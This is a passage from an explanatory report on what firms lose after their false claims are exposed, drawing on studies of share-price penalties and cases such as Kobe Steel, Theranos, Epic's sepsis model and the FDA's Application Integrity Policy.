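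However, the researchers deliberately set their estimate of the correction high. For each firm, they took the largest annual write-off between the end of the violation and the end of the case, even though many write-offs had nothing to do with the false accounts. They then converted it to market value using the typical ratio for the industry. Raising that ratio by half still left a reputational penalty more than five times the legal penalties. The researchers also could not measure some of the losses, because 190 of the 384 firms failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended. The true penalty is therefore unlikely to have been small, but the $2.71 figure is imprecise.

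The correction is harder to estimate for a technical claim. If Tarnwell admits that its filter removes 91% of lead, not 99%, some customers will leave because they want a better filter. The profit lost from these customers is part of the correction, because they would also have left an honest company that had printed 91% from the start. The reputational penalty covers the profit lost from customers who leave because they no longer believe Tarnwell. Few companies publish a figure that separates the two losses.

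### Whether the people responsible pay

The reputational penalty falls on shareholders, most of whom had no part in the deception. Its effect on managers depends on how many shares they own and whether they keep their jobs. Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018) examined this in *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, which covers misconduct between 2003 and 2015, when many commentators thought American enforcement had become lax.

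Researchers compared what executives gained from misconduct, through bonuses, share sales and the rising value of their holdings, with what they lost after it was discovered. The average gain was $10 million and the average loss was $26.7 million, but 25.9% of the executives gained more than they lost. They held fewer shares in their companies than those who lost money, and only 7% of them lost their jobs around the time the misconduct was exposed, compared with 39% of the whole sample.

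Only 2.7% of executives in SEC enforcement actions benefited overall from misconduct, compared with 24.1% in shareholder lawsuits and 32.1% in restatements, where a company corrects its past accounts. In the lawsuits the fraud was only alleged, and in the restatements Amiram and colleagues inferred it from a steep fall in the share price, so some of the executives who kept their jobs may have done nothing wrong.

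All these executives had been caught, but if the chance of discovery were only 25%, a figure Amiram and colleagues take from earlier research, more than half of them could have expected when they began that they would profit.

It is less clear whether penalties have weakened. In a companion paper on the period before 2003, Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that 93% of the individuals named in enforcement actions lost their jobs, but this is not directly comparable with the later study's 39%. The earlier figure counts departures up to the end of the regulatory process and covers only people the authorities had pursued. The later study includes many people the authorities had not pursued, and excludes anyone under investigation by the Department of Justice, who might have gone to prison. Its results are better evidence that shareholders' losses do not reliably deter managers than that deterrence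 has declined.

### Who was deceived

Investors' reactions are hard to measure in American cases because the news comes out over several years, with rumours in between. British cases were simpler until about 2011, because the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, normally announced nothing until it had finished an investigation, and then published the misconduct and the penalty together. British shareholders also very rarely sue. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) used these announcements, along with a few from the London Stock Exchange, to measure the whole reaction over three days.

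The study began with 341 cases from 2001 to 2011 and kept the 40 that involved a listed company, a known penalty and no earlier leak that the researchers could find. These cases count as adjudicated because regulators had made formal findings, although most firms had agreed to settle for a lower penalty. On average, the companies lost 1.68% of their value. Fines and compensation accounted for 0.27%. The remaining 1.41% was the reputational penalty, which was about nine times the fines alone and five times both combined.

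They then divided the cases into 26 that harmed the firm's own customers or investors and 14 that harmed third parties (people who did not deal with the firm).

| | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Typical misconduct | Selling unsuitable products, misleading advertisements, late announcements | Weak money-laundering controls, failures to report trades, market manipulation |
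| Abnormal return | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation, as a share of firm value | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Reputational penalty | 2.31% | None |

The small rise in the right-hand column is not statistically significant. This suggests that investors did not react to a ruling that a bank had failed to guard against money laundering, or were perhaps mildly relieved that it had not cheated its customers.

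The sample is small, at forty cases, and the contrast is weaker in some of the tests. When Armour and colleagues controlled for firm size, industry and the financial crisis, the gap in reputational penalty between the two groups fell from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points. When they put back most of the cases they had excluded, the loss for wrongs against customers and investors fell to 1.32%. The reaction to third-party wrongs stayed close to zero in every version. They also considered whether shares fell because firms had to give up a profitable practice, but among wrongs against customers and investors, losses were no greater when the practice had clearly been profitable.

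Research on pollution, which mostly harms outsiders, suggests the same. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value when news of a violation came out, but only about as much as the legal penalties would cost them. According to the investment firm Mirova's summary of the same title, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 but had documented fines for only 148, so the comparison rests on less than a third of the cases.

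Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. They also found no significant reputational penalty in more recent cases. Average legal penalties, the one cost that polluters did face, had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the value of the firms.

The likely explanation is that a reputational penalty consists of worse terms from the people who deal with the firm. A household that Tarnwell has misled about its filters can buy another brand, but if Tarnwell's factory releases solvent into a river and reports that the discharge is clean, the villagers downstream can't respond that way because they aren't customers. Customers could punish Tarnwell on the village's behalf, or trust its filters less because the same managers approve both claims. Share prices suggest that investors don't expect many customers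 to do either.

Most of this evidence concerns harm, which need not involve false statements. The closest cases to misrepresentation are the seven in the British sample where firms failed to report trades properly, too few to settle much. We can therefore only infer that false technical claims follow the same pattern, but the inference is plausible because the explanation does not depend on how the firm caused the harm.

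If the inference is right, market discipline is strongest for claims about what a product does for its buyer and weakest for claims about its effects on everyone else. An AI company that exaggerates how well its model writes code disappoints paying customers. If it exaggerates how well its safeguards stop the model from helping criminals, most of the victims may be people who have never used the model. Many real claims matter to both groups. For example, a driver who paid extra for a low-emission car has been misled as a buyer if the emissions figure is false, and also has an interest in clean air.

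A VoxEU column on the British study concludes that regulators should impose much greater penalties for wrongs against third parties, because the market adds so little to the penalty. In the sample, fines for these wrongs were slightly higher relative to firm value than fines for other wrongs (0.19% compared with 0.13%), but firms paid no compensation, so their total cost was lower.

### Whether investors believe the next report

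Accounting researchers gauge whether investors still believe a firm that misled them by measuring how strongly its share price reacts to later earnings reports. This is a more direct measure of belief than the fall in share price after the exposure, which shows how much investors expect the exposure to cost. Profits that beat expectations normally raise the share price, but they raise it less if investors doubt the figures. The size of the reaction relative to the surprise is called the earnings response coefficient.

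Wilson (2008), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Decline in the Information Content of Earnings Following Restatements*, found that investors reacted less to companies' earnings news after the companies restated their accounts, but that the reaction soon recovered. Chen, Cheng and Lo (2014), in *Is the Decline in the Information Content of Earnings Following Restatements Short-Lived?*, questioned the recovery after separating material restatements from the rest. They found that investors reacted less to earnings news for close to three years after a material restatement, compared with one quarter after other restatements.

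A buyer using Bayes' rule would behave roughly this way, forgiving a minor correction quickly and remaining suspicious after a serious one. But this behavior isn't pure evidence of distrust, because a company in the middle of a scandal may also have erratic profits. Investors would sensibly react less to a good quarter that might not last, even if they believed every figure.

Companies can try to regain investors' trust faster by improving their governance. In *Restoring Trust after Fraud*, Farber (2005) studied 87 firms that the SEC had identified as manipulating their accounts. Before detection, these firms had fewer outside directors and held fewer audit committee meetings than comparable firms. Three years after detection, they had as many outside directors and held more audit committee meetings. Stock analysts and large institutional investors did not return in greater numbers, but the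 firms that had improved their governance earned better share returns, even after accounting for their profits.

*Reputation Repair after a Serious Restatement* (Chakravarthy, deHaan and Rajgopal, 2014) used company press releases to study a wider range of repair efforts. Restating firms directed these efforts at customers, employees and local communities as well as investors, and share prices tended to respond well. Neither study can show that the efforts caused the recovery, because firms choose whether to make them and a company with a sound business can better afford to. Dishonest managers can also appoint outside directors, so an appointment is good evidence of change only if the new directors can find out what the managers would prefer to hide.

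### Exposed AI claims

There is little direct evidence on AI washing, which means making false or exaggerated statements about a firm's use of AI or what its AI can do. No study of AI claims exposed as misleading seems to exist yet that is comparable to Karpoff, Lee and Martin's work on false accounts. Most of the recent research examines what firms gain from AI claims before anyone challenges them.

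AI claims can sharply raise a firm's share price. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* (2026), shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose more than 580% in one day after it announced that it would sell its shoe business and become an AI infrastructure company. That announcement may be entirely true, but a gain this large gives firms with less to announce a strong incentive to exaggerate. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a paper on AI washing in China, cites findings by Li (2025) that AI talk raised share prices around earnings announcements, but that only actual AI activity was associated with positive abnormal returns over the following 180 trading days. Investors may therefore eventually discount empty talk even if nobody exposes it, but a manager who sells shares in the first week can still profit.

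Evidence on what happens after an accusation is mostly anecdotal. Fortune (2026) reports that shares in the data company Innodata fell 30% after a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, attacked its claims about AI. The accusation is unproven, and the short seller stood to gain if investors believed it. Even if it were true, the size of a one-day fall would not show how much came from distrust of the company and how much from investors learning that its technology was weaker than they had thought.

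Zhang and Damani (2026), in *The Cost of AI Washing*, took a more systematic approach, but they studied cryptocurrency tokens with AI branding, not company shares. After the SEC's early actions against AI washing in traditional finance, these tokens lost much more value than similar tokens without the branding. The reaction had weakened by the third action. Zhang and Damani interpret this as investors learning quickly, though investors could also have stopped seeing such cases as news. The SEC's actions did not target the tokens' issuers, so the result shows suspicion spreading across a category but provides little evidence about the penalty for the firm that made the claim.

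Researchers will soon have more cases to study. CRA (2026), an economics consultancy, counts 21 AI-related securities class actions in the United States in 2025 and seven in the first quarter of 2026. Keystone, another consultancy, counts about 16 for 2025, which suggests that the two define "AI-related" differently. Both counts are of allegations, some of which will fail.

Measuring the losses will also be difficult, because AI news about one company often moves the shares of others. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of the legal and professional publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, whose shares fell after the AI developer Anthropic announced a product. If one of those publishers had admitted exaggerating its own AI product that day, an event study that ignored Anthropic's announcement would have attributed the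 whole fall to the admission. Comparing that publisher only with the other two would remove the effect of Anthropic's news, but it could also hide part of the penalty if the admission had made investors doubt the other publishers' AI claims too.

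## How buyers respond to suppliers caught misleading them

A buyer who learns that a supplier has misled people can keep buying from it but pay less, ask for a warranty, test the goods on delivery or insist on a certificate from an outside laboratory. Switching suppliers is usually the most expensive response, although it costs a household very little if two similar products are on the same shelf.

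### What decides the choice

Suppose a landlord wants to fit Tarnwell's new filters throughout a building. If the filters don't remove the lead, he will lose $20,000 in replacements and compensation for tenants. In the worked example, one exposed false claim cut belief in Tarnwell's next claim from 91% to 68%. The landlord's expected loss from taking the firm's word therefore rises from about $1,800 to $6,400.

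A buyer is considering a batch of filters from Tarnwell, a supplier that has been caught misleading customers. A laboratory will test the batch for $3,000 before he pays Tarnwell, and he can refuse the batch if it fails. A rival with a clean record would charge $4,000 more than Tarnwell, and its filters might also fail.

| Response | Expected cost before the exposure | Expected cost after it |
|---|---|---|
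| Take Tarnwell's word | $1,800 | $6,400 |
| Test the batch first | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Switch to the rival | $5,800 | $5,800 |

The landlord should trust Tarnwell before the exposure and test afterwards. If the test cost $7,000, he should switch suppliers instead. Tarnwell could keep him from testing by cutting its price by $3,400, the difference between the first two figures in the last column.

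The result also depends on who suffers if the filters fail. If the tenants bear three quarters of the harm and cannot trace it to the buyer, his own expected loss after Tarnwell's exposure is only $1,600, so he will accept its claims without checking them even though he knows its record.

A warranty for the full $20,000 is worth only $640 to a landlord if the chance of anyone discovering the lead is one in ten. An outside certificate can be much better value, because ten landlords can share a $3,000 test for $300 each. In industry, however, the supplier often writes the certificate itself, which makes it just another claim by the firm.

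### Car buyers after the Volkswagen scandal

Few drivers can measure a car's emissions, so those who no longer trust a carmaker can do little except offer less for its cars or buy another make. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that lowered their emissions during official tests. Volkswagen admitted this and later pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, measured how the Volkswagen emissions scandal affected the other German carmakers. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another that the event should not have affected. They also used a demand model, which infers from people's choices how much they would pay for a car, to estimate the lost trust in dollars.

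Consumers' valuation of the other German makers' vehicles fell by an average of $2,057, and those makers' annual sales fell by 34.6%. Such a large loss of sales from a drop in valuation that is modest for an expensive car suggests that many buyers had an alternative they liked almost as much. The comparison could also reflect other problems that affected only German carmakers at the time.

Buyers in 2015 had little way of knowing whether the other German carmakers were cheating too, but some of their suspicion later looked reasonable. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American government allegations that it had also cheated on diesel emissions tests, without admitting them. In 2021 the European Commission ruled that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had colluded to avoid competing on emissions cleaning, though the ruling was not about faked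 tests.

### The certificates behind two lost satellites

Industrial buyers have laboratories and engineers, but they buy too many parts to test them all. NASA lost two scientific satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory in 2009 and Glory in 2011, when their Taurus XL rockets failed. In both launches the fairing, the shell that protects the satellite during ascent through the atmosphere, did not separate on command. NASA reported that the board investigating the Glory failure had no wreckage to examine and relied on simulations, tests of similar hardware and flight data. Neither original investigation identified a technical root cause.

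Years later, NASA's investigators traced the failures to aluminium in the joint that should have broken to release the fairing. Sapa Profiles, Inc. (SPI), an Oregon company, had made the aluminium and certified its strength to Orbital Sciences, which built the rocket. NASA says it does some testing itself but cannot retest every component, so it pays suppliers to test and certify certain parts.

The certificates were supposed to report the results of tensile tests, in which a machine pulls a metal sample apart and records the force. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results* describes how SPI's staff faked the results. From about 1996 to 2006, a plant manager led a scheme to change failing numbers by hand before they were typed onto certificates. From about 2002 to 2015, the supervisor of the testing laboratory led another to alter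 results in the computer system. He also told employees to run the machines too fast and to cut samples in ways that broke the rules. The motive was partly a bonus tied to the plant's output.

SPI and its parent company admitted falsifying the certificates and that their aluminium went into joints of this kind in NASA's rockets. They did not admit that the aluminium caused the two failures in which the satellites were lost. SPI disputes NASA's conclusion that it did, and no court has ruled on the question.

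If NASA is right, compensation covered little of the loss. NASA puts the cost of the failed missions at more than $700 million. In 2019, eight years after the second launch, the companies agreed to pay all the victims together about $46 million, less than 7% of NASA's figure. NASA had also spent about $9 million investigating how much SPI's aluminium affected its operations, and replacing the joints in missiles supplied to the Missile Defense Agency would cost about $15 million.

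SPI then tried to reduce buyers' need to rely on its word. Its owner, Hydro (2019), says it spent over $14 million on equipment that automates tensile testing across its North American plants, which makes results harder to alter by hand. Hydro also says that SPI reported the misconduct to the government and its customers. The Justice Department gave the companies credit for cooperating and for these reforms, but withheld some because they had not volunteered the full extent of the misconduct. A buyer deciding how much an admission should count in a supplier's favour would want to know whether it was complete.

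### Why Kobe Steel kept most of its customers

In October 2017 Kobe Steel, then Japan's third-largest steelmaker, admitted shipping metal with false inspection data. Fortune (2017) reported that about 4% of the aluminium and copper products the company shipped in the year to August 2017 carried false labels. A court later fined the company ¥100 million. The court found that three plants had sent about 300 false certificates in a year, according to The Japan Times (2019). Prosecutors said the practice had gone on for more than 40 years.

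Kobe Steel's own *Report on investigation into the causes* (2017) shows how customers' behaviour shaped the fraud. Plants accepted orders without checking whether they could meet the specifications. When products fell short, some employees judged them by whether customers complained. Kobe suspects that these employees falsified data only within the range that would avoid complaints, and came to treat a lack of complaints as approval. Some employees asked customers to relax a specification, but few customers would agree to change terms the company had already accepted.

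Such employees might have been more careful if customers had retested a few deliveries. A customer can catch a supplier that falsifies certificates by testing only some of its deliveries, because finding one false certificate is enough to justify suspicion. If 4% of deliveries had false certificates and a customer tested 57 deliveries at random, it would have a 90% chance of finding at least one false certificate (1 − 0.96<sup>57</sup> = 0.90). In practice it might need to test more, since a product that narrowly misses its specification could pass a second test by luck, and some customers will have received few false certificates or none.

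After the exposure, customers wanted the data behind the certificates. Kobe's technical staff visited them with the serial numbers of the affected products and the actual test results, or estimates where Kobe had no results. Customers and the firms they supplied also audited Kobe's plants where they thought it necessary. Many customers agreed to keep buying, and some were asked to accept looser specifications temporarily.

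Switching suppliers would often have been difficult. The Fiscal Times' *Kobe Steel's data fabrication leaves manufacturers scrambling* (2017) reports that Hitachi planned to replace parts made with Kobe's metal in the undercarriages of bullet trains but could not replace those in the train bodies. Hitachi was considering a claim for compensation, and the railway company JR West said it would make one. Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Mazda found no safety problems in the aluminium they had bought directly from Kobe, but Toyota, for one, was still checking parts from its other suppliers.

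Customers who wanted to leave Kobe Steel needed another supplier. UACJ, a rival aluminium producer, said requests were arriving "bit by bit" and that some of its mills were already close to full, according to Steel Technology's *Japan's UACJ wins orders from Kobe Steel customers*. Because of the scandal, UACJ also inspected its own data earlier than planned and reported finding no fabrication.

A Kobe Steel executive told reporters that customers had cancelled orders or moved to competitors, but that the company could not yet say how much this had cost it, according to The National's *Japan's Kobe Steel slides further into mire as data scandal spreads*. One of its copper plants lost a national quality certificate for some products. In February 2018 the company estimated that the scandal had reduced that year's profit by around ¥10 billion, but it still expected a net profit of ¥45 billion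 (The Japan Times, 2018). Sales of aluminium and copper rose 8.1% over the financial year, according to AlCircle's *Kobe Steel posts 63.19 billion yen profit in FY2017*. The increase is weak evidence that customers forgave the company, because half of that year came before the exposure and demand for metal was strong.

Customers had good reason not to rely on Kobe Steel's first count of those affected. The company's self-inspection identified 525 affected customers, but staff at one plant interfered with it, so the company appointed a committee of outside lawyers. Kobe Steel (2018) reported another 163 affected customers in cases that came to light after the committee began work, although the totals may count some customers more than once. By then, checks had confirmed the safety of the products sold to 520 of the original 525. Most of the metal was apparently good enough for its purpose,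 which may be another reason so many customers stayed.

### When the buyer is a government

A government can stop all its agencies from buying from a supplier, a sanction that no single customer of Kobe Steel had. NASA suspended SPI from federal contracting on 30 September 2015, and the company was still suspended when it agreed to plead guilty in April 2019.

The US government's rules for dealing with such suppliers are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which officials began to rewrite in 2025. Under the long-standing version, an official must find that a company has a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics before awarding it a contract. An agency can suspend a supplier on "adequate evidence" of fraud or similar misconduct while an investigation or court case continues. It can also debar a supplier for a fixed period, generally no more than three years, based on a conviction,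 a civil judgment or a preponderance of the evidence. Both measures are meant to protect the government, not to punish, so a supplier can argue that it has removed the cause of the problem. SPI's suspension had already lasted longer than an ordinary debarment.

Agencies also rate contractors on matters such as quality, cost and punctuality, and officials consult these past-performance ratings when choosing between later bids. The ratings help officials identify suppliers that deliver late, but are much less useful for detecting skilled deception, because an official who believes a false certificate will give the supplier good marks for quality. They also mainly cover companies that hold government contracts. SPI sold its aluminium to those companies, so a rating of the rocket's builder would have revealed little about SPI.

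The threat of exclusion deters a firm only if the government can do without that firm. Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999), in *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence*, studied how defence contractors' share prices responded to news of fraud investigations or indictments. Contractors outside the 100 largest suffered substantial losses, while those among the 100 largest lost little. They attribute this difference to the influence of the largest contractors, on which the Department of Defense depends for weapons that few others can make. Suspending one of them could cut off the department's supply of spare parts or leave a ship half-built. Size could also explain part of the difference, because one fraudulent contract is a smaller share of a large company's business.

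### Why Walgreens did not check

Walgreens, an American pharmacy chain, did not insist on a simple check of a supplier's claims. In 2010 it began negotiating with Theranos, a start-up that claimed its device could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed Theranos, describes the talks in *Bad Blood* (2018). Walgreens hired a laboratory consultant, who asked to see Theranos's laboratory and proposed comparing its results for 50 patients with those from Stanford Hospital. Theranos refused both requests. The consultant advised caution, but Walgreens went ahead. Carreyrou reports that one executive feared CVS, a competitor, would sign a deal with Theranos if Walgreens did not.

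Theranos's refusal to allow a comparison of blood results was itself evidence, because the comparison would not have revealed the inside of its device, which it had reasons to keep secret. Walgreens also received a favourable report with the drug company Pfizer's logo on it, which seemed to supply the missing check. Theranos had written the report itself, and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, admitted at her trial that she had added the logo without permission.

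Walgreens opened Theranos centres in about 40 shops, nearly all in Arizona. It ended the partnership in 2016, after Theranos had voided two years of results from its device, and sued to recover the $140 million it had invested. The case reportedly settled for less than $30 million. Theranos was running out of money, and a supplier in that position cannot honour much of a guarantee. In 2022 a jury convicted Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. Walgreens's claims against the company remain allegations.

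A comparison of 50 patients would have cost very little next to $140 million. The landlord's calculation explains the decision only if Walgreens factored in the risk that insisting on the test would lose it the deal to CVS. Walgreens also did not expect to bear all the harm from a wrong blood result, which injures the patient first. Patients later sued Walgreens too, and in 2023 it agreed to pay $44 million without admitting wrongdoing.

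### Hospitals and a model that predicts sepsis

One of the best-known outside checks of predictive AI in hospitals was of a model from Epic, a company that sells electronic patient records. The model scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it, although Epic had published little about how well it worked.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The main measure was the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. This chance would be 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

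| | Epic's information | Measured at Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking the two patients correctly | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Patients with sepsis whom the model missed | – | 67% |
| Hospital stays that set off an alert | – | 18% |
| Alerts that were for a patient with sepsis | – | 12% |

The last three figures use an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended. At that threshold, staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and would still have missed two thirds of the cases.

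The gap does not show that Epic misrepresented its model. The two sets of figures use different definitions of sepsis, and the Michigan researchers argued that Epic's definition depended partly on whether doctors had already billed for sepsis or treated it. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The shortfall is therefore inferred, and what Epic knew is not established. Hospitals needed to know how the model would perform on their own patients, so whether Epic had misrepresented it hardly mattered to them.

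In 2022 the medical news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later found that the model did about as well as guessing at Michigan when they counted only predictions made before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from information about what the doctors were already doing, which a buyer could not have learned from a single accuracy figure.

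### Whether buyers now test AI for themselves

Many hospitals still did not test the predictive models they used. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, most of which came from the company that supplied their patient-record software. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias. About four in ten were therefore relying on someone else's accuracy figures, though practice may have improved since 2023.

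Hospitals may keep a supplier and use its model untested because the alternatives are expensive. A model that comes with the records system costs little to switch on, but testing it takes statisticians and months of patient data, and replacing the supplier would mean replacing the whole hospital's records system. Small hospitals can afford neither, so they would gain most from sharing the cost of one test. However, Michigan's result would not settle whether the model works at a hospital with different patients.

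Evidence on other companies is thinner. Andreessen Horowitz (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, surveyed 100 chief information officers and reported that they used public benchmarks as a first filter, then chose using their own data and staff feedback. Their companies were large and had technical staff, and the officers may have described a more careful process to an investor than they actually followed.

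Under a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, American government agencies must now test "high-impact" AI, such as systems that affect people's rights or safety, before using it. An agency without access to the model or its data has to test by sending it queries and observing the answers. Most buyers can readily do this, and it would have caught a product as poor as the one Theranos sold. But an agency could easily miss a rare failure in a few hundred queries.

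## How regulators treat firms that have misled them

A government agency can usually order a manufacturer to hand over its test results, but the agency rarely has the staff or money to repeat the tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, relies mainly on data that the manufacturer produced or paid for when deciding whether a drug can go on sale. If some of that data turns out to be false, the agency has to decide what to do about the rest.

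### Why regulators rely on a firm's own data

Aircraft production shows how little an agency can check for itself. Final assembly alone involves more than 2,400 manufacturing processes for Boeing's 737 and 4,400 for its 787, according to *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. In three years the FAA completed just over 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers, far more than the 54 its rules required but too few to cover thousands of processes.

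Regulators start by assuming that firms are honest. A drug company always has to show that its drug is safe and effective, but the FDA's scientists normally assume that the results in the application are the ones the laboratory got. After a serious misrepresentation, the agency drops that assumption, and the company must prove that its records are genuine before the FDA will consider what they show about the drug.

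Investors and buyers can also demand proof, but a regulator can keep the product off the market until the firm provides it. A regulator also has more reason to insist. In the worked example, buyers were 68% confident in Tarnwell's next claim after one false claim was exposed. A landlord might accept that uncertainty for a lower price, but a lower price wouldn't compensate patients for a drug with a one in three chance of not working.

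### The FDA's Application Integrity Policy

After a scandal over generic drugs, the FDA wrote rules for companies that had misled it. Congress began investigating in 1988. By July 1991, investigators had found that four FDA employees had taken illegal gratuities from generic drug companies and that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications, according to FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991). That document set out the rules, now called the Application Integrity Policy.

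FDA generally applies its integrity policy only when it has evidence that a firm's misconduct forms a pattern or practice and is serious enough to cast real doubt on the firm's data. *Application Integrity Policy*, the agency's manual for its staff, defines a pattern as more than one instance. An untrue statement must be material, but it can be an omission. Staff do not have to show that anyone meant to deceive, because repeated errors caused by incompetence or negligence also count. This standard suits an agency deciding whether it can use the data, but it means that a firm under the policy has not necessarily lied.

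The agency then decides how much of the firm's work to suspect. If the problem affects only one application, the agency can usually just reject it. If the firm has poor controls or untrustworthy staff, the agency can apply the policy to everything from one factory or to all of the firm's applications. As with Tarnwell's kitchen and shower filters, suspicion should extend to everything the cause of the false claim could have affected.

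Once the policy applies, FDA scientists stop reviewing the affected applications until the agency is satisfied that the data are reliable. The delay is expensive because competitors can reach the market first. If an application contains fraudulent data, the FDA usually refuses it or withdraws its approval, even when the firm offers to replace the data. The firm has to submit a new application that identifies the false parts of the old one, and its chief executive or another top official should certify that the new one is accurate.

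The firm must also search its records for every other instance of wrongdoing, with the help of a qualified outside consultant. Any report the consultant gives the firm should go to the FDA at the same time, which makes it harder for the firm to soften or bury the findings. The FDA also runs its own investigation, which is a useful precaution because the firm is paying the consultant.

Next, the firm commits in writing to a corrective plan signed by its chief executive or an equivalent official. The firm must remove the people involved from authority over anything the FDA regulates, introduce controls to prevent a recurrence, and retest or recall products if necessary.

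Finally, FDA inspectors return to the firm to look for positive evidence that its data are now reliable, since finding no new fraud isn't enough. If they are satisfied, the agency resumes reviewing all the applications it had put on hold. It cannot resume only some of them, although it can make exceptions earlier for products that patients badly need.

Firms have stayed on FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* for anywhere from months to decades. Diagnostic Products Corporation was on it for 18 months, PLUS Orthopedics for about three and a half years, Applied Biotech for just over five and Hill Dermaceuticals for ten. Eleven firms remain, and five of them have gone out of business as far as the agency knows. The list does not show whether the policy caused any of those failures, and a firm that falsifies its data may already have been in trouble.

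### Ranbaxy

The best-known firm on the list is Ranbaxy, once one of India's largest makers of generic drugs. Dinesh Thakur, who had recently left the company, told the FDA in 2005 that Ranbaxy was falsifying data. The agency sent a warning letter about Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib in 2006. In September 2008 it sent two more and stopped imports from several Ranbaxy facilities, which kept 30 generic drugs out of the United States, according to the Indian news site Rediff.

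In February 2009 the FDA announced that Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib factory had falsified data and test results in approved and pending applications, and applied the Application Integrity Policy to it (FDA, 2009). Karst (2009), in *Ranbaxy's Manufacturing Woes Deepen; FDA Invokes AIP Against Paonta Sahib Facility*, quotes the agency's finding that Ranbaxy had "submitted untrue statements of material fact". At that point the FDA had no evidence that Ranbaxy drugs already on sale failed its quality standards, but it stopped its reviews because it could no longer tell good applications from bad ones.

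Much of the false data concerned stability tests, which measure whether a drug keeps its strength and purity over time. A manufacturer stores samples under set conditions and tests them at intervals of several months. Ranbaxy ran some of these tests weeks or months later than it reported, and sometimes ran several within days of each other. Its American subsidiary admitted making false statements to the FDA about this when it pleaded guilty in 2013, and agreed to pay $500 million to settle the criminal and civil cases. The civil claims that went beyond the plea remain allegations.

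In 2012 Ranbaxy accepted a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. The FDA used it to stop other Ranbaxy factories from supplying the American market, first Mohali in 2013 and then Toansa in 2014. Inspectors found that staff at Toansa had retested failing materials until they passed, without reporting the failures. Another Indian company, Sun Pharma, took over Ranbaxy in 2015. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*, the agency let Mohali resume operations in 2017 but sent Sun a non-compliance letter about the factory in 2023.

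The Paonta Sahib factory was still on the FDA's list in August 2026, more than 17 years after the agency added it. A change of owner was evidently not enough to get it removed. The factory may have failed to meet the conditions for removal, or Sun may have decided that meeting them was not worth the cost.

### Laboratories whose data the FDA no longer accepts

More recently, the FDA has applied similar reasoning to laboratories that test medical devices for manufacturers. FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* names three Chinese laboratories, CCIC Huatongwei, SDWH and Mid-Link, that the agency determined had copied results from other studies or created false or otherwise invalid data. The FDA now rejects all study data from these facilities until they have dealt with the problem.

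The FDA sanctioned Mid-Link in stages, sending a warning letter in September 2024, another letter in December and the rejection letter in February 2025, according to Mezher's *FDA admonishes Chinese device testing lab for falsified studies, copied data* (2025). The evidence included implausible results, and FDA Law Blog's *Medical Device Notification Warns of Continued Data Integrity Concerns* mentions an animal study with implausible bleeding assessments and weight gains in pigs. The consultancy Lachman Consultants (2026) notes that the agency considered all three laboratories' responses before confirming its conclusions. The cases therefore count as adjudicated, although the agency that made the accusations also ruled on them.

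The FDA rejects every study from these laboratories because a well-copied study looks like a real one, and the agency would have to reinvestigate each study to find the good ones. This is hard on a device maker that paid for an honest study, but the FDA prefers to leave that risk with device makers, who choose the laboratories. In *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024), the agency had already told them to vet laboratories and verify all results themselves. They must do so even when the FDA itself has accredited the laboratory, according to FDA Law Blog's *Bad Labs! Bad Labs?*.

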